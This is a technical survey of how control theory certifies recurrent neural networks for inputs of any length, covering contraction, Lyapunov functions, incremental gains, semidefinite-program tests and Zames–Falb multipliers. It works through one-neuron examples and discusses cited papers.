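# Contraction, Lyapunov and integral quadratic constraint certificates for recurrent neural networks

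## What it means to certify a recurrent network for all time

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks to recognise speech, clean up video and model physical plants inside controllers. Each hidden state depends on the previous one, so a disturbance at one step can affect every later step, and the network runs for as long as its input lasts. A guarantee about it is therefore of limited use unless it holds for sequences of any length.

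Control theory supplies guarantees of this kind. Control engineers work with feedback loops that run indefinitely, and since Aleksandr Lyapunov's work in the 1890s they have used certificates to prove claims about them. A certificate is a mathematical object, often a single matrix, with checkable properties that together prove a claim about the system. For a recurrent network, the claim usually concerns how far the hidden state can move or how much a change in the input can change the output.

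### Why a finite test settles so little

The plain recurrent network has the update and output map

xₜ₊₁ = σ(W xₜ + U uₜ + b),  yₜ = C xₜ + d.

Here xₜ is the hidden state at step t, uₜ the input and yₜ the output. W, U, C, b and d are the trained weights. The activation σ is a fixed scalar function that acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1, or ReLU, which maps v to max(0, v).

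The obvious way to check whether a recurrent network is stable is to run it. In *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing*, Tanay, Sootla and colleagues (2020) retrained a published video denoiser and ran it on four sequences of 1600 frames, roughly a minute of footage each. Developers typically train such networks on clips of at most 10 frames. On all four sequences, picture quality held steady for between 200 and 1500 frames and then collapsed permanently. The researchers also used gradient descent over the input frames to search for a sequence that makes the output diverge. Finding one proves the network unstable, but failing to find one gives only what they call "reasonable confidence" that it is stable, not proof.

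Unrolling goes further than testing because it lets a verifier prove a claim about every input sequence of length T. It rewrites T steps of the network as a feed-forward network with T copies of the same layer. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, show the limit of such a proof with a toy example, in which one ReLU neuron adds each input to its previous value and the inputs lie between −3 and 3. After t steps the output is at most 3t, so a proof that it stays below 16 for five steps is sound. That proof doesn't cover step six, when the output can reach 18.

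The unrolled network also grows in proportion to T, and the worst-case computation for exact verification grows exponentially with network size. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, avoid this exponential growth by relaxing the problem, and they bound how much the last output can change when the inputs and the initial state change. Their computation still uses a vector of dimension mN + n(N+1) for n hidden units, m inputs and a chosen length N, so it must be rerun for each length. They also point out that when the loop amplifies perturbations, the true Lipschitz constant tends to infinity with the length, so no length-independent bound exists.

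A certificate covers runs of every length by induction, which requires checking only a single step. One shows that if a property holds at step t, it also holds at step t+1 whatever the input. The search for such a property can fail even when the network is well behaved, and no method can avoid this in every case. The network xₜ₊₁ = sat(D xₜ), where sat clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1, is a recurrent network with no input and a crude piecewise-linear version of tanh. Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rational matrix D, whether this network is globally asymptotically stable, meaning that every run tends to zero and runs that start near zero stay near it. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) builds on their result to prove a similar impossibility for controllers that solve an optimization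 problem at every step.

Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, extended the result to ReLU networks using the identity sat(v) = ReLU(v+1) − ReLU(v−1) − 1. His own method searches for a certificate by solving a family of optimization problems of increasing size, and he pointed out that, because of undecidability, nobody can compute in advance how large a problem will suffice. If a given problem has no solution, we learn nothing about the network.

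### The network as a linear system in feedback

Nearly all the certificates in this field start from one rewriting, which control theorists call the Lur'e form. It collects everything linear on one side and leaves only the activations on the other. In the notation of Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, it reads

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B₁ wₜ + B₂ uₜ + bₓ,

vₜ = C₁ xₜ + D₁₁ wₜ + D₁₂ uₜ + bᵥ,

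yₜ = C₂ xₜ + D₂₁ wₜ + D₂₂ uₜ + bₒ,

wₜ = σ(vₜ).

The vector v is the input to the activations and w is their output. The plain network is the case A = 0, B₁ = I, B₂ = 0, C₁ = W, D₁₁ = 0, D₁₂ = U. A nonzero D₁₁ lets the activations within one step depend on one another, which adds layers or an equation to solve at each step.

Now take two runs of the same network and subtract them. The biases drop out, and the differences Δx, Δu, Δv, Δw and Δy obey the same linear equations. What remains is to describe how Δw depends on Δv, and here one gives up the exact shape of the activation in exchange for an inequality. The slope of tanh or ReLU between any two points p and q lies between 0 and 1:

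0 ≤ (σ(p) − σ(q)) / (p − q) ≤ 1.

This is the slope restriction. Fixing q = 0 gives the weaker sector bound, which places the graph of the activation between the horizontal axis and the line w = v. For each neuron, the slope restriction is equivalent to the quadratic inequality (Δv − Δw)Δw ≥ 0 (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021, *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*). The field favors quadratic inequalities because they combine easily with quadratic energy functions. But every function with slopes between 0 and 1 satisfies this inequality, so any claim proved from it alone must hold for all of those functions. This requirement causes much of the looseness (conservatism) of certificates.

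### Contraction, and two networks with one neuron

Revay and colleagues call a network contracting if there are constants K > 0 and α, with 0 ≤ α < 1, such that any two runs with the same input sequence and starting states a and b satisfy

|xₜᵃ − xₜᵇ| ≤ K αᵗ |a − b|.

The influence of the starting state dies out exponentially, at rate α. One-neuron networks are enough to show what this demands.

Network A is xₜ₊₁ = tanh(0.8 xₜ + uₜ), and its output is its state. Because tanh has slope at most 1, the differences Δ between two runs satisfy |Δxₜ₊₁| ≤ |0.8 Δxₜ + Δuₜ|. With equal inputs, each step multiplies the gap between the states by at most 0.8, so Network A contracts with K = 1 and α = 0.8.

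Network B is xₜ₊₁ = tanh(1.5 xₜ + uₜ), again with the state as output. At u = 0, the equation x = tanh(1.5x) has three solutions: zero and two points near +0.858 and −0.858. The update has slope 1.5 at zero, so runs move away from there. At the outer points the slope is about 0.39, so runs settle there. With zero input, two runs that start slightly above and slightly below zero end about 1.72 apart and stay there. No K and α can satisfy the definition, so no method can give Network B a global contraction certificate. The lack of contraction lets the network store one bit, which only a sufficiently strong input can erase. Under a constant input larger than about 0.208 in size, the network has only one rest point.

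Both networks keep their state between −1 and 1 forever, as does every network with a tanh state, so boundedness alone is a trivial property for them. Manchester and colleagues note that such networks can be chaotic inside their bounded region, with nearby runs separating rapidly. Tanay and colleagues describe the same problem in practice, where a sigmoid formally bounds the output of an unstable video network but the picture still saturates.

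Networks with many neurons need a suitable measure of distance. Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of the update with respect to the state. If some positive definite matrix P and some ρ < 1 satisfy JᵀPJ ⪯ ρP at every state and every input, then the distance √(ΔxᵀPΔx) shrinks at every step and the network contracts. (The sign ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite.) Tran, Rüffer and Kellett prove this discrete-time version of a condition due to the Soviet mathematician Demidovič in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016). They also prove that a system with differentiable updates contracts exactly when some such measure of distance exists, provided the measure may vary with state and time. A search restricted to one constant P can therefore miss networks that contract.

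A system can converge from every starting point without being contracting. In an example from Tran and colleagues, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ/√(xₜ² + 1), every run tends to zero, but only about as fast as 1/√t. A tanh neuron with weight exactly 1 behaves much the same way.

### Energy functions and gains

Lyapunov's idea was to prove stability without solving the equations. For a network without input, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), one looks for a function V that is never negative and that drops at every step:

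V(x) − V(f(x)) ≥ ε|x|² for all x, with some ε > 0.

Summing over time reduces the left side to V(x₀) minus a nonnegative term, so the sum of |xₜ|² is at most V(x₀)/ε and the state must tend to zero. For a linear system xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ, we can take V(x) = xᵀPx, and the condition becomes P ≻ 0 and AᵀPA − P ≺ 0. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), meaning that the unknown entries of P appear linearly in a matrix that must be definite. A semidefinite program (SDP) minimises a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. SDPs are convex, so a solver does not get stuck at a local optimum.

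In a linear system, the difference between two runs with the same input obeys the same equation as a single run without input, so stability of the zero state and contraction are equivalent. A nonlinear network can have a stable zero state without being contracting, so most notions here have both an ordinary form and an incremental form, which concerns differences between runs.

The ℓ2 gain measures what an input can do. Call the sum of squares of a signal over time its energy. The ℓ2 gain is the smallest γ such that, from a zero start, the output energy never exceeds γ² times the input energy. The incremental ℓ2 gain is the smallest γ such that, for any two runs from the same start and over any number of steps,

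Σ |Δyₜ|² ≤ γ² Σ |Δuₜ|².

It is a Lipschitz constant for the map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences. To prove it one uses a storage function S, a relative of the Lyapunov function that may rise, but only by as much as the input pays for:

S(Δxₜ₊₁) − S(Δxₜ) ≤ γ²|Δuₜ|² − |Δyₜ|².

With S nonnegative and S(0) = 0, summing over time gives the gain bound at once.

Network A has a certificate that one can check by hand. Take γ = 5 and S(Δx) = 5Δx². Since |Δxₜ₊₁| ≤ |0.8Δxₜ + Δuₜ|, the right side of the storage inequality exceeds the left by at least

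25Δu² − Δx² − 5(0.8Δx + Δu)² + 5Δx² = 0.8(Δx − 5Δu)²,

which is never negative. So the incremental gain of Network A is at most 5 for sequences of every length. The bound is also tight. Near zero tanh has slope 1 and the network acts like xₜ₊₁ = 0.8xₜ + uₜ, where a constant input change moves the rest state by 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times as much. In the true network a constant input of 0.01 moves it from 0 to about 0.0498.

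The global gain of 5 describes only the network's most sensitive region. Around a constant input of 1, the state sits near 0.94, where tanh is almost flat, and a small change in the input moves the state by only about 0.12 times that change. An exact global gain can therefore be about forty times too large for the inputs of interest.

Network B has no finite gain of either kind. If the state starts at zero, a tiny pulse sends it to one of the outer rest points, where it stays, so a fixed amount of input energy produces unlimited output energy. The neuron with weight 1 has no finite gain either, because a small constant input u moves its rest state to about the cube root of 3u, which exceeds any fixed multiple of u when u is small enough.

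### Bounds for inputs that never stop

Energy is an awkward measure for an input that goes on forever. Input-to-state stability (ISS) uses the largest input so far. In the definition that Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, adopt, a network is ISS if every run satisfies

|xₜ| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + g(max |u|).

The function β grows with the size of the start and shrinks to zero as t grows (class KL). The function g is zero at zero and increases without bound (class K∞). The incremental version, δISS, puts differences everywhere:

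|Δxₜ| ≤ β(|Δx₀|, t) + g(max |Δu|).

For Network A the bound is |Δxₜ| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|Δx₀| + 5 max|Δu|. If the state starts at zero and the input never exceeds 0.1 in size, the state stays within 0.5. The true limit is about 0.39, and the range of tanh alone gives only the trivial limit of 1.

Contraction implies both δISS and a finite incremental gain, provided that the same constants K and α hold for all inputs and that the update and output have bounded sensitivity. One input sequence can be turned into the other by changing one step at a time. A change of size |Δuₛ| at step s moves the next state by at most L|Δuₛ|, where L bounds the sensitivity of the update to its input. Contraction then shrinks the effect by Kα after one further step, Kα² after two, and so on. The total effect is at most KL/(1 − α) times the largest input change, and the same factor bounds the state energy. For Network A it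 is again 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* (2024) lists this exponential form of δISS among the standard properties of contracting systems in both discrete and continuous time.

δISS implies ISS when the network rests at zero under zero input, because any run can then be compared with the one that stays at zero. A network with biases may not rest at zero, in which case the bound on the state includes an added constant. A finite incremental gain implies a finite ordinary gain by the same comparison. Bonassi and colleagues stress another consequence of δISS, that all runs converge to one rest point under a constant input. Network B lacks this property, and it is not even ISS, because its state does not decay when the input is zero.

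Most of these implications do not hold in reverse. A bounded state does not imply ISS, as Network B shows. A finite incremental gain does not imply contraction, because the output may not depend on the part of the state that fails to contract. Contraction does not imply a bounded state in general. Tran and colleagues give a system whose trajectories approach one another at rate 1/2 while all of them go to minus infinity under an input that keeps growing. This cannot happen with a tanh state, which is always bounded.

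### Three ways to obtain a guarantee

One approach searches for a certificate for a network that is already trained. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) derives a large SDP whose solution proves that the runs of a linear plant in feedback with a neural network converge to one another, and gives an upper bound on the incremental ℓ2 gain. A second approach builds in the guarantee before training. Revay and colleagues construct a map from unconstrained numbers to network weights that produces only contracting networks, so ordinary gradient descent can train them. A third approach gives a solver a specific query, such as whether inputs between −3 and 3 can push the output to 16 within a given number of steps. Jacoby and colleagues answer such queries without unrolling the network by finding an inductive invariant, in their case a bound on the hidden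 state that, if it holds at one step, also holds at the next.

An SDP certificate covers all inputs at once and usually bounds a gain or a rate, while a solver can check a precise property over a particular set of inputs. The approaches also differ in how loose their answers are and in how much computation they need as the network grows. Building contraction into the network may be too restrictive, because a network that keeps a bit indefinitely, such as Network B, cannot be globally contracting, and many tasks seem to need such memory. Most SDP solvers use floating-point arithmetic and return a matrix that satisfies the inequalities only approximately, which raises doubts about whether their certificates can be trusted. Newer architectures such as selective state-space models and attention do not fit the Lur'e form with fixed weights as neatly, and it is less clear which of the three approaches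 has the advantage for them.

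## Certifying a trained network with one semidefinite program

A single semidefinite program built from the weights of a trained recurrent network can bound the network's sensitivity for inputs of every length. The number of time steps does not appear in the program. The analysis does not depend on the training method, so it works on a network that somebody else trained, and it leaves the weights alone, so it does not change the network's accuracy. Anyone can check the result by testing whether one matrix is negative semidefinite, without solving the program again. These are good reasons to train without constraints and certify afterwards, but the solver may find no certificate, which leaves the engineer with a finished network and no guarantee.

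### Origins in absolute stability

The test descends from a problem that Lur'e and Postnikov posed in 1944. A linear system and a nonlinear function are connected in a feedback loop, and the problem is to find which linear systems keep the loop stable for every function whose graph lies in a given sector. Control theorists call this property absolute stability. Checking only the straight lines through the origin with slopes in the sector is not enough to establish it. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it was, and Kalman proposed a variant in 1957 that also limits the slope of the nonlinear function. The timeline in Lund University's *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017) notes that both conjectures were false and dates Popov's solution to 1960.

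The circle criterion, from the same period, is a sufficient condition for stability that can be checked by hand for small networks. When a sinusoid enters the linear part at w, the activation's output, the response at v, the activation's input, can be written as a complex number that holds amplitude and phase. If the activation lies in the sector between slopes 0 and 1 and the linear part is stable by itself, the loop is stable when the real part of this number stays below 1 at every frequency. For Network A the response at frequency ω is 0.8e^(−iω), whose real part never exceeds 0.8. For Network B the real part reaches 1.5 at frequency zero, so the criterion fails.

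The Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma replaces a condition on infinitely many frequencies, which is awkward to check by computer, with one LMI, so these criteria can be checked by convex optimization. Yakubovich also introduced integral quadratic constraints in the 1960s, according to KTH's research page *Integral quadratic constraints*. Megretski and Rantzer (1997), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, turned the idea into a general framework. It describes each difficult component by a quadratic inequality, summed over time, that the component's input and output signals satisfy. A single theorem then covers every component that can be described this way.

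Researchers were applying these ideas to recurrent networks by 1995. That year, Suykens and Vandewalle's *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks* rewrote such networks as an alternating chain of linear maps and sector-bounded functions, called an NLq system, and derived sufficient conditions for global stability. Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1997), in *NLq theory*, listed several architectures that fit this form, including neural state space models and multilayer Hopfield networks. Steil and Ritter (1999), in *Maximisation of stability ranges for recurrent neural networks subject to on-line adaptation*, studied networks whose weights keep changing in use. They started from Popov's theorem and used an LMI solver to maximise the certified range of weights. Barabanov and Prokhorov published *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*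 in 2002.

### Deriving the test

The modern test for the incremental gain needs only the Lur'e form, a storage function and the slope restriction. The derivation here is close to the one Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) give in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, except that they also treat the weights as unknowns.

Take two runs of the network and write Δx⁺ for the difference between their next states. Let the storage function be S(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx, where P is an unknown positive definite matrix. The incremental gain is at most γ if every step satisfies

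S(Δx⁺) − S(Δx) + |Δy|² − γ²|Δu|² ≤ 0.

Here Δx⁺ depends on Δw, the difference between the activation outputs. If Δw could be any vector at all, the inequality would fail, because a large Δw makes S(Δx⁺) large while nothing else compensates. The slope restriction supplies the missing information. For neuron i it gives (Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ)Δwᵢ ≥ 0. Multiply this by 2λᵢ, where λᵢ is an unknown nonnegative weight, and add up over the neurons:

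2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≥ 0,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ. This matrix is the multiplier. Now demand something stronger than the storage inequality, namely that

S(Δx⁺) − S(Δx) + |Δy|² − γ²|Δu|² + 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx, Δw and Δu, including combinations that no pair of runs can produce. When the vectors do come from two runs, the last term is nonnegative, so one can delete it and the storage inequality remains. When they don't, the last term may be very negative, and this is what makes the demand satisfiable. Control theorists call the manoeuvre the S-procedure.

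Summation over the steps 0 to T cancels all the intermediate storage values and leaves

S(Δx at step T+1) − S(Δx at step 0) + Σ|Δy|² ≤ γ² Σ|Δu|².

As before, this gives the gain bound for every length when the runs start together.

What remains is to turn "for all vectors" into something a solver can handle. Δx⁺, Δv and Δy are linear in Δx, Δw and Δu, so the whole left side of the stronger inequality is a quadratic form in those three vectors, and it is never positive exactly when its matrix is negative semidefinite. For the plain network, where Δx⁺ = Δw, Δv = WΔx + UΔu and Δy = CΔx, the condition is

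```
[ CᵀC − P    WᵀΛ       0    ]
[ ΛW         P − 2Λ    ΛU   ]  ⪯  0
[ 0          UᵀΛ      −γ²I  ]
```

With W, U and C fixed, the matrix inequality is linear in the unknowns P, Λ and γ², so it is an LMI. Minimizing γ² subject to it is a semidefinite program. If W is also a variable, the product ΛW makes the problem nonconvex, and training under such a constraint needs a change of variables.

Certifying contraction alone requires only that the LMI's matrix be negative definite after removing the row and column for Δu and the CᵀC term. Setting P = Λ = I then gives the familiar condition that the largest singular value of W is below 1. Setting Λ = P for any diagonal P gives WᵀPW ≺ P, a simple form of the diagonal scaling that Suykens and colleagues list among their criteria. Without these restrictions on P and Λ, the LMI allows any positive definite P and a separate Λ, so it certifies at least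 as many networks as either condition.

A two-neuron example shows the difference. Let W have the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), a matrix that Manchester and colleagues use to make a different point. Its largest singular value is about 2.06, so the singular-value condition fails, but the test succeeds with P = Λ = diag(1, 6). The second neuron's next value does not depend on the hidden state, so a gap in that neuron disappears after one step, and from then on the gap in the first neuron at least halves at every step. During that initial step, however, a small gap in the second neuron can produce a gap twice as large in the first, which increases the ordinary distance. P weights a gap in the second neuron heavily enough that the weighted distance still decreases.

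### Network A by hand

For Network A, xₜ₊₁ = tanh(0.8xₜ + uₜ), everything is a scalar. Take P = 5, λ = 5 and γ = 5. The storage function 5Δx² is the one from the earlier hand check, the multiplier term is 10Δw(0.8Δx + Δu − Δw), and the left side of the inequality is

5Δw² − 5Δx² + Δx² − 25Δu² + 10Δw(0.8Δx + Δu − Δw).

Completing the square twice turns this into

−5(Δw − 0.8Δx − Δu)² − 0.8(Δx − 5Δu)².

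The expression is never positive, so the LMI recovers the gain bound of 5. It is zero when Δu = 1, Δx = 5 and Δw = 5, which is the slope-1 case that makes this bound tight. Because the expression reaches zero, the optimal certificate lies on the boundary of the permitted set, and a small rounding error by the solver can push it outside.

For Network B the search must fail. With weight 1.5 in place of 0.8, the part of the matrix for Δx and Δw is negative semidefinite only if (P − 1)(2λ − P) ≥ 2.25λ². The left side is less than P(2λ − P), which is at most λ², so no P and λ can satisfy the inequality, whatever γ is.

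The test can also fail for a network that behaves well. Suppose Network B has an added bias of 3, so that xₜ₊₁ = tanh(1.5xₜ + 3 + uₜ), and the input never exceeds 0.5 in size. After one step the state lies between −1 and 1, so the activation only receives values above 1, where the slope of tanh is below 0.42. Each further step therefore shrinks the gap between two runs to at most 63% of its size. The LMI is still infeasible, because it contains neither the bias nor the input limit and so is the same as for Network B.

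### Stability, gain and incremental gain

A pure stability test has no input and no second run. It applies to a network that rests at zero, and it requires

S(x⁺) − S(x) + 2(v − w)ᵀΛw ≤ −ε|x|²

for all x and w, where the multiplier term now comes from the sector bound. S is then an ordinary Lyapunov function. An ordinary ℓ2-gain test puts the input and output back and requires the sum of the storage change, |y|² − γ²|u|² and the multiplier term to be nonpositive. The incremental test does the same with differences in place of signals.

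Lyapunov and contraction tests differ in what they assume. Revay and colleagues argue that Lyapunov functions are unsuitable for learned models with inputs, because one must construct them around a solution already known to be stable, while such a model is meant to produce new solutions for new inputs. With a diagonal multiplier, however, the two tests are computationally the same, because the inequalities w(v − w) ≥ 0 and Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0 have the same form and lead to the same matrix. A diagonal-multiplier certificate that zero is stable therefore also certifies contraction, and one for the ordinary gain also covers the incremental gain. As a result, the test can never certify a network that is stable at zero but not contracting.

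This requires facts that hold for a single run but not for the difference between two runs. All neurons in a layer share the same activation function, so within a single run the slope restriction also holds between two different neurons. It need not hold between their changes from one run to another. Suppose that, between two runs, the input of one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 and that of another rises from −2 to 0. The first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. No single function that passes through the origin with slopes between 0 and 1 can map 1 to 1 and 2 to 0, because it would have to decrease.

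*Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop with two states and one ReLU, scaled by a factor α. The circle criterion proves stability up to α = 0.651. Constraints that only ReLU satisfies, applied over twelve steps at once, prove it up to about 181, and at α = 100 all twenty of the paper's simulated runs converged to zero. However, the loop cannot be contracting at α = 100, because when inputs are large enough to keep the ReLU active in two runs, the difference between the runs follows a linear recursion and grows by a factor of about 199 per step.

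The circle criterion is loose even for its own class of functions. In the same loop, every activation with slopes between 0 and 1 leaves the system stable for α below 1.087. The criterion falls short of this because its constraint applies to each time step separately, so the test also covers activations that change from step to step. This extra coverage is unnecessary for a single run, where the activation is fixed, but it is more realistic when comparing two runs, because the ratio Δw/Δv changes as the runs move along the curve.

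*An Incremental Input-to-State Stability Condition for a Class of Recurrent Neural Networks* (D'Amico, La Bella and Farina, 2024) gives a condition for δISS that becomes an LMI for some architectures, and shows that it is less conservative than earlier conditions. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) derives LMIs for global stability and for stability within a region.

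### Size and solve time

The matrix in the LMI for the plain network has 2n + m rows for n hidden units and m inputs, and there are n(n+1)/2 + n + 1 unknowns. The published examples are small. Vahedi Noori and colleagues bound the ordinary gain of a network with four states, two ReLUs, three inputs and three outputs. Using only the slope restriction, one step at a time, the solver takes 0.28 seconds and returns a bound of 34.4. In their most elaborate version, which uses constraints specific to ReLU over six steps, it takes 1.25 seconds and returns 3.13, so the basic bound is at least ten times the true gain. They leave larger networks to future work.

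Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2020), in *l_2 Induced Norm Analysis of Discrete-Time LTI Systems for Nonnegative Input Signals*, test a network of six ReLU neurons. The largest singular value of its weight matrix is 0.96, so the simplest condition already certifies it. They then add offsets between −8 and 8 to two of the weights and map the pairs of offsets for which a diagonally scaled test still succeeds. Using the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative enlarges this set of pairs.

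Computing time and memory grow quickly for networks larger than these examples. A standard interior-point solver repeatedly solves a dense system of linear equations with one row per unknown. At 1,000 hidden units there are about 500,000 unknowns, and storing the system in double precision takes about two terabytes. Restricting P to a diagonal matrix cuts the unknowns to about 2,000, but a diagonal P cannot certify some networks that a full P can.

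### RNN-SDP: a bound for a chosen length

Hamelbeck and Schiffer use the same slope restriction without a storage function. Their method, RNN-SDP, unrolls N steps and looks for the smallest L such that

|Δy at step N|² ≤ L² (|Δx₀|² + Σ|Δu|²).

Each neuron has its own multiplier at each step, and a semidefinite program minimizes L². Nothing in the solution carries over from one step to the next, so each length needs its own program. For a fixed N, the program covers only the last output. To cover every output up to step N, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve one program for each length up to N and take the largest L.

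Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 tanh networks to predict the water levels in three connected tanks, using simulated sequences of length 100. To judge how tight the bounds are, they searched for pairs of inputs and initial states that produce a large change in the output. Ten million random pairs gave consistently low estimates, especially for long sequences. Gradient ascent from five starting points did better. At length 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the value from gradient ascent. For longer sequences, the gap settled at roughly 30%. The bounds may be tighter than that, since gradient ascent can miss the worst case, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the gap mainly to approximations that accumulate over the steps.

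They also tried using the fact that engineers usually scale inputs to lie between −1 and 1. From this range, they computed an interval for each neuron's input at each step, and from that interval a narrower range of slopes. This lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average, because the scaled inputs still reach the region around zero, where tanh is steepest. The same calculation would make a large difference in the biased one-neuron network above.

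Hamelbeck and Schiffer include the initial state because controllers that plan ahead with a network, as in model predictive control, restart it repeatedly, so the effect of a wrong initial state never has time to fade. The definition of incremental gain that Revay and colleagues use in 2020 has a term for different initial states, which is S(Δx₀) in the derivation above. Hamelbeck and Schiffer are therefore only partly right when they write that those certificates leave this effect out. But the program minimizes only γ, so this term can be large. Adding the linear constraint P ⪯ γ²I bounds the output energy by γ² times the combined energy of the input change and the initial difference. The certificate for Network A already satisfies this constraint, since 5 is less than 25.

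They also object that the gain over a whole sequence can be smaller than the gain over its first steps. If the inputs change by 4 and then 3, and the outputs by 5 and then 0, the ratio of output change to input change in ℓ2 norm is 1 over both steps but 1.25 over the first step alone. The incremental gain avoids this problem because its bound must hold for every number of steps, including one, so γ must be at least 1.25 in this example.

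A storage function S can also bound the last output for sequences of any length if S(Δx⁺) − S(Δx) ≤ |Δu|² and |Δy|² ≤ L²S(Δx), with P ⪯ I to cover the initial state. For Network A, S(Δx) = 0.36Δx² works because the slack in the first inequality is at least (0.36Δx − 0.8Δu)². This gives L = 5/3 at every length. RNN-SDP can be considerably tighter for short horizons. For a single step it gives 1.28, which is exact.

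Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained the 100 tank networks with a penalty whenever the largest singular value of W exceeded 1, and stopped only once it was below 1, so P = Λ = I certifies every network as contracting. They did not run a storage-function test on these networks, which would have allowed a comparison of the two approaches, and they report neither the number of hidden units nor the solve times. With 20 hidden units, three inputs and N = 100, RNN-SDP would need a matrix with 2,320 rows, while the storage-function LMI would need one with 43.

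## Tighter descriptions of the activation function: Zames–Falb multipliers and constraints for ReLU

The basic LMI constrains each neuron separately at each time step, so its certificates must also hold for a network whose activation functions differ between neurons and change over time. Control theorists have known since the 1960s how to use the function being always the same, and doing so can lower a gain bound by a factor of ten. But this extra information describes a single run of the network, and almost none of it remains valid for comparing two runs.

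### One function for every neuron

Let z = v − w be the part of a neuron's input that the activation removes. If the activation σ has slopes between 0 and 1, then σ(v) and v − σ(v) both rise, or at least never fall, as v grows. So of two neurons that share σ, the one with the larger input has the larger w and the larger z, ties aside, and

(w₁ − w₂)(z₁ − z₂) ≥ 0.

This rules out the impossible pair from the previous section, with inputs v = (1, 2) and outputs w = (1, 0). Each neuron satisfies its own constraint, because w₁z₁ and w₂z₂ are both zero, but the product above is (1 − 0)(0 − 2) = −2.

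A matrix Q can weight such comparisons across a whole layer, giving the constraint wᵀQz ≥ 0. The constraint holds whenever Q is doubly hyperdominant, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and each row and column has a nonnegative sum. The diagonal multiplier Λ of the basic test is the special case where all off-diagonal entries are zero. Comparing two neurons is the case where Q has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

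By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of the entrywise products of two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order. Since w and z are in the same order, shuffling the entries of z cannot increase wᵀz, so wᵀ(I − R)z ≥ 0 for every matrix R that shuffles the entries of a vector. A doubly hyperdominant matrix whose rows and columns all sum to zero is a nonnegative combination of such matrices I − R, so it satisfies the same inequality. If σ(0) = 0, we can handle larger row and column sums by adding a fictitious neuron with zero input and zero output. Willems and Brockett published inequalities of this kind for stability analysis in 1968, and Willems treated them at length in a 1971 monograph.

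Replacing Λ by Q keeps the test an LMI, because the conditions on Q are linear inequalities in its entries. The number of free weights rises from n to n².

### One function at every time step

The two lists can equally well run over time. Suppose that a single neuron turns an input of 1 into 1 at one step and an input of 2 into 0 at a later step. It has then changed its function, and the same product exposes it. For one neuron and any time shift j, the rearrangement argument gives

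Σₖ w(k) z(k) ≥ Σₖ w(k) z(k − j).

Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the continuous-time version, the area inequality, from the fact that the integral of a nondecreasing function is convex. Now choose weights mⱼ that are zero or negative for every j except 0 and whose total is at least zero. Adding up the shifted inequalities shows that

Σₖ w(k) Σⱼ mⱼ z(k − j) ≥ 0.

The weights mⱼ form a filter called a Zames–Falb multiplier. The shift j may be negative, so the filter can use later values of z as well as earlier ones. If the activation is odd, as tanh is, the weights other than m₀ may have either sign, provided their absolute values sum to at most m₀.

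For a loop with one activation, let G(ω) be the frequency response of the linear part and M(ω) that of the filter. The circle criterion requires 1 − G(ω) to have a positive real part at every frequency ω. With the filter, M(ω)(1 − G(ω)) must have a positive real part instead. Multiplying by M(ω) rotates 1 − G(ω) in the complex plane, so the new condition may hold at a frequency where the circle criterion fails. Finding a filter is difficult because the same one has to work at all frequencies.

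Turner credits the idea of Zames–Falb multipliers to R. O'Shea, whose mathematics was not quite right. Zames and Falb supplied the proof for a single activation in 1968. Safonov and Kulkarni extended the multipliers to several channels in 2000, and in 2002 Kulkarni and Safonov described the multipliers for repeated monotone functions, the case needed for a network layer.

### The test with a finite horizon

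To search by computer, one lets the filter reach back only N steps, which makes it a finite-impulse-response filter. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, set this out for a layer of m neurons. The unknowns are 2N + 1 matrices Q₋ₙ, …, Q₀, …, Qₙ, here with n = N, each of size m by m. All their entries must be zero or negative except those on the diagonal of Q₀. Placed side by side, the matrices must have row sums of at least zero, and stacked on top of one another, column sums of at least zero. Then for every final time T,

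Σₖ [ w(k)ᵀ(Q₀z(k) + Q₁z(k−1) + … + Qₙz(k−N)) + (w(k−1)ᵀQ₋₁ + … + w(k−N)ᵀQ₋ₙ) z(k) ] ≥ 0,

where k runs from 0 to T and all signals are zero before time 0.

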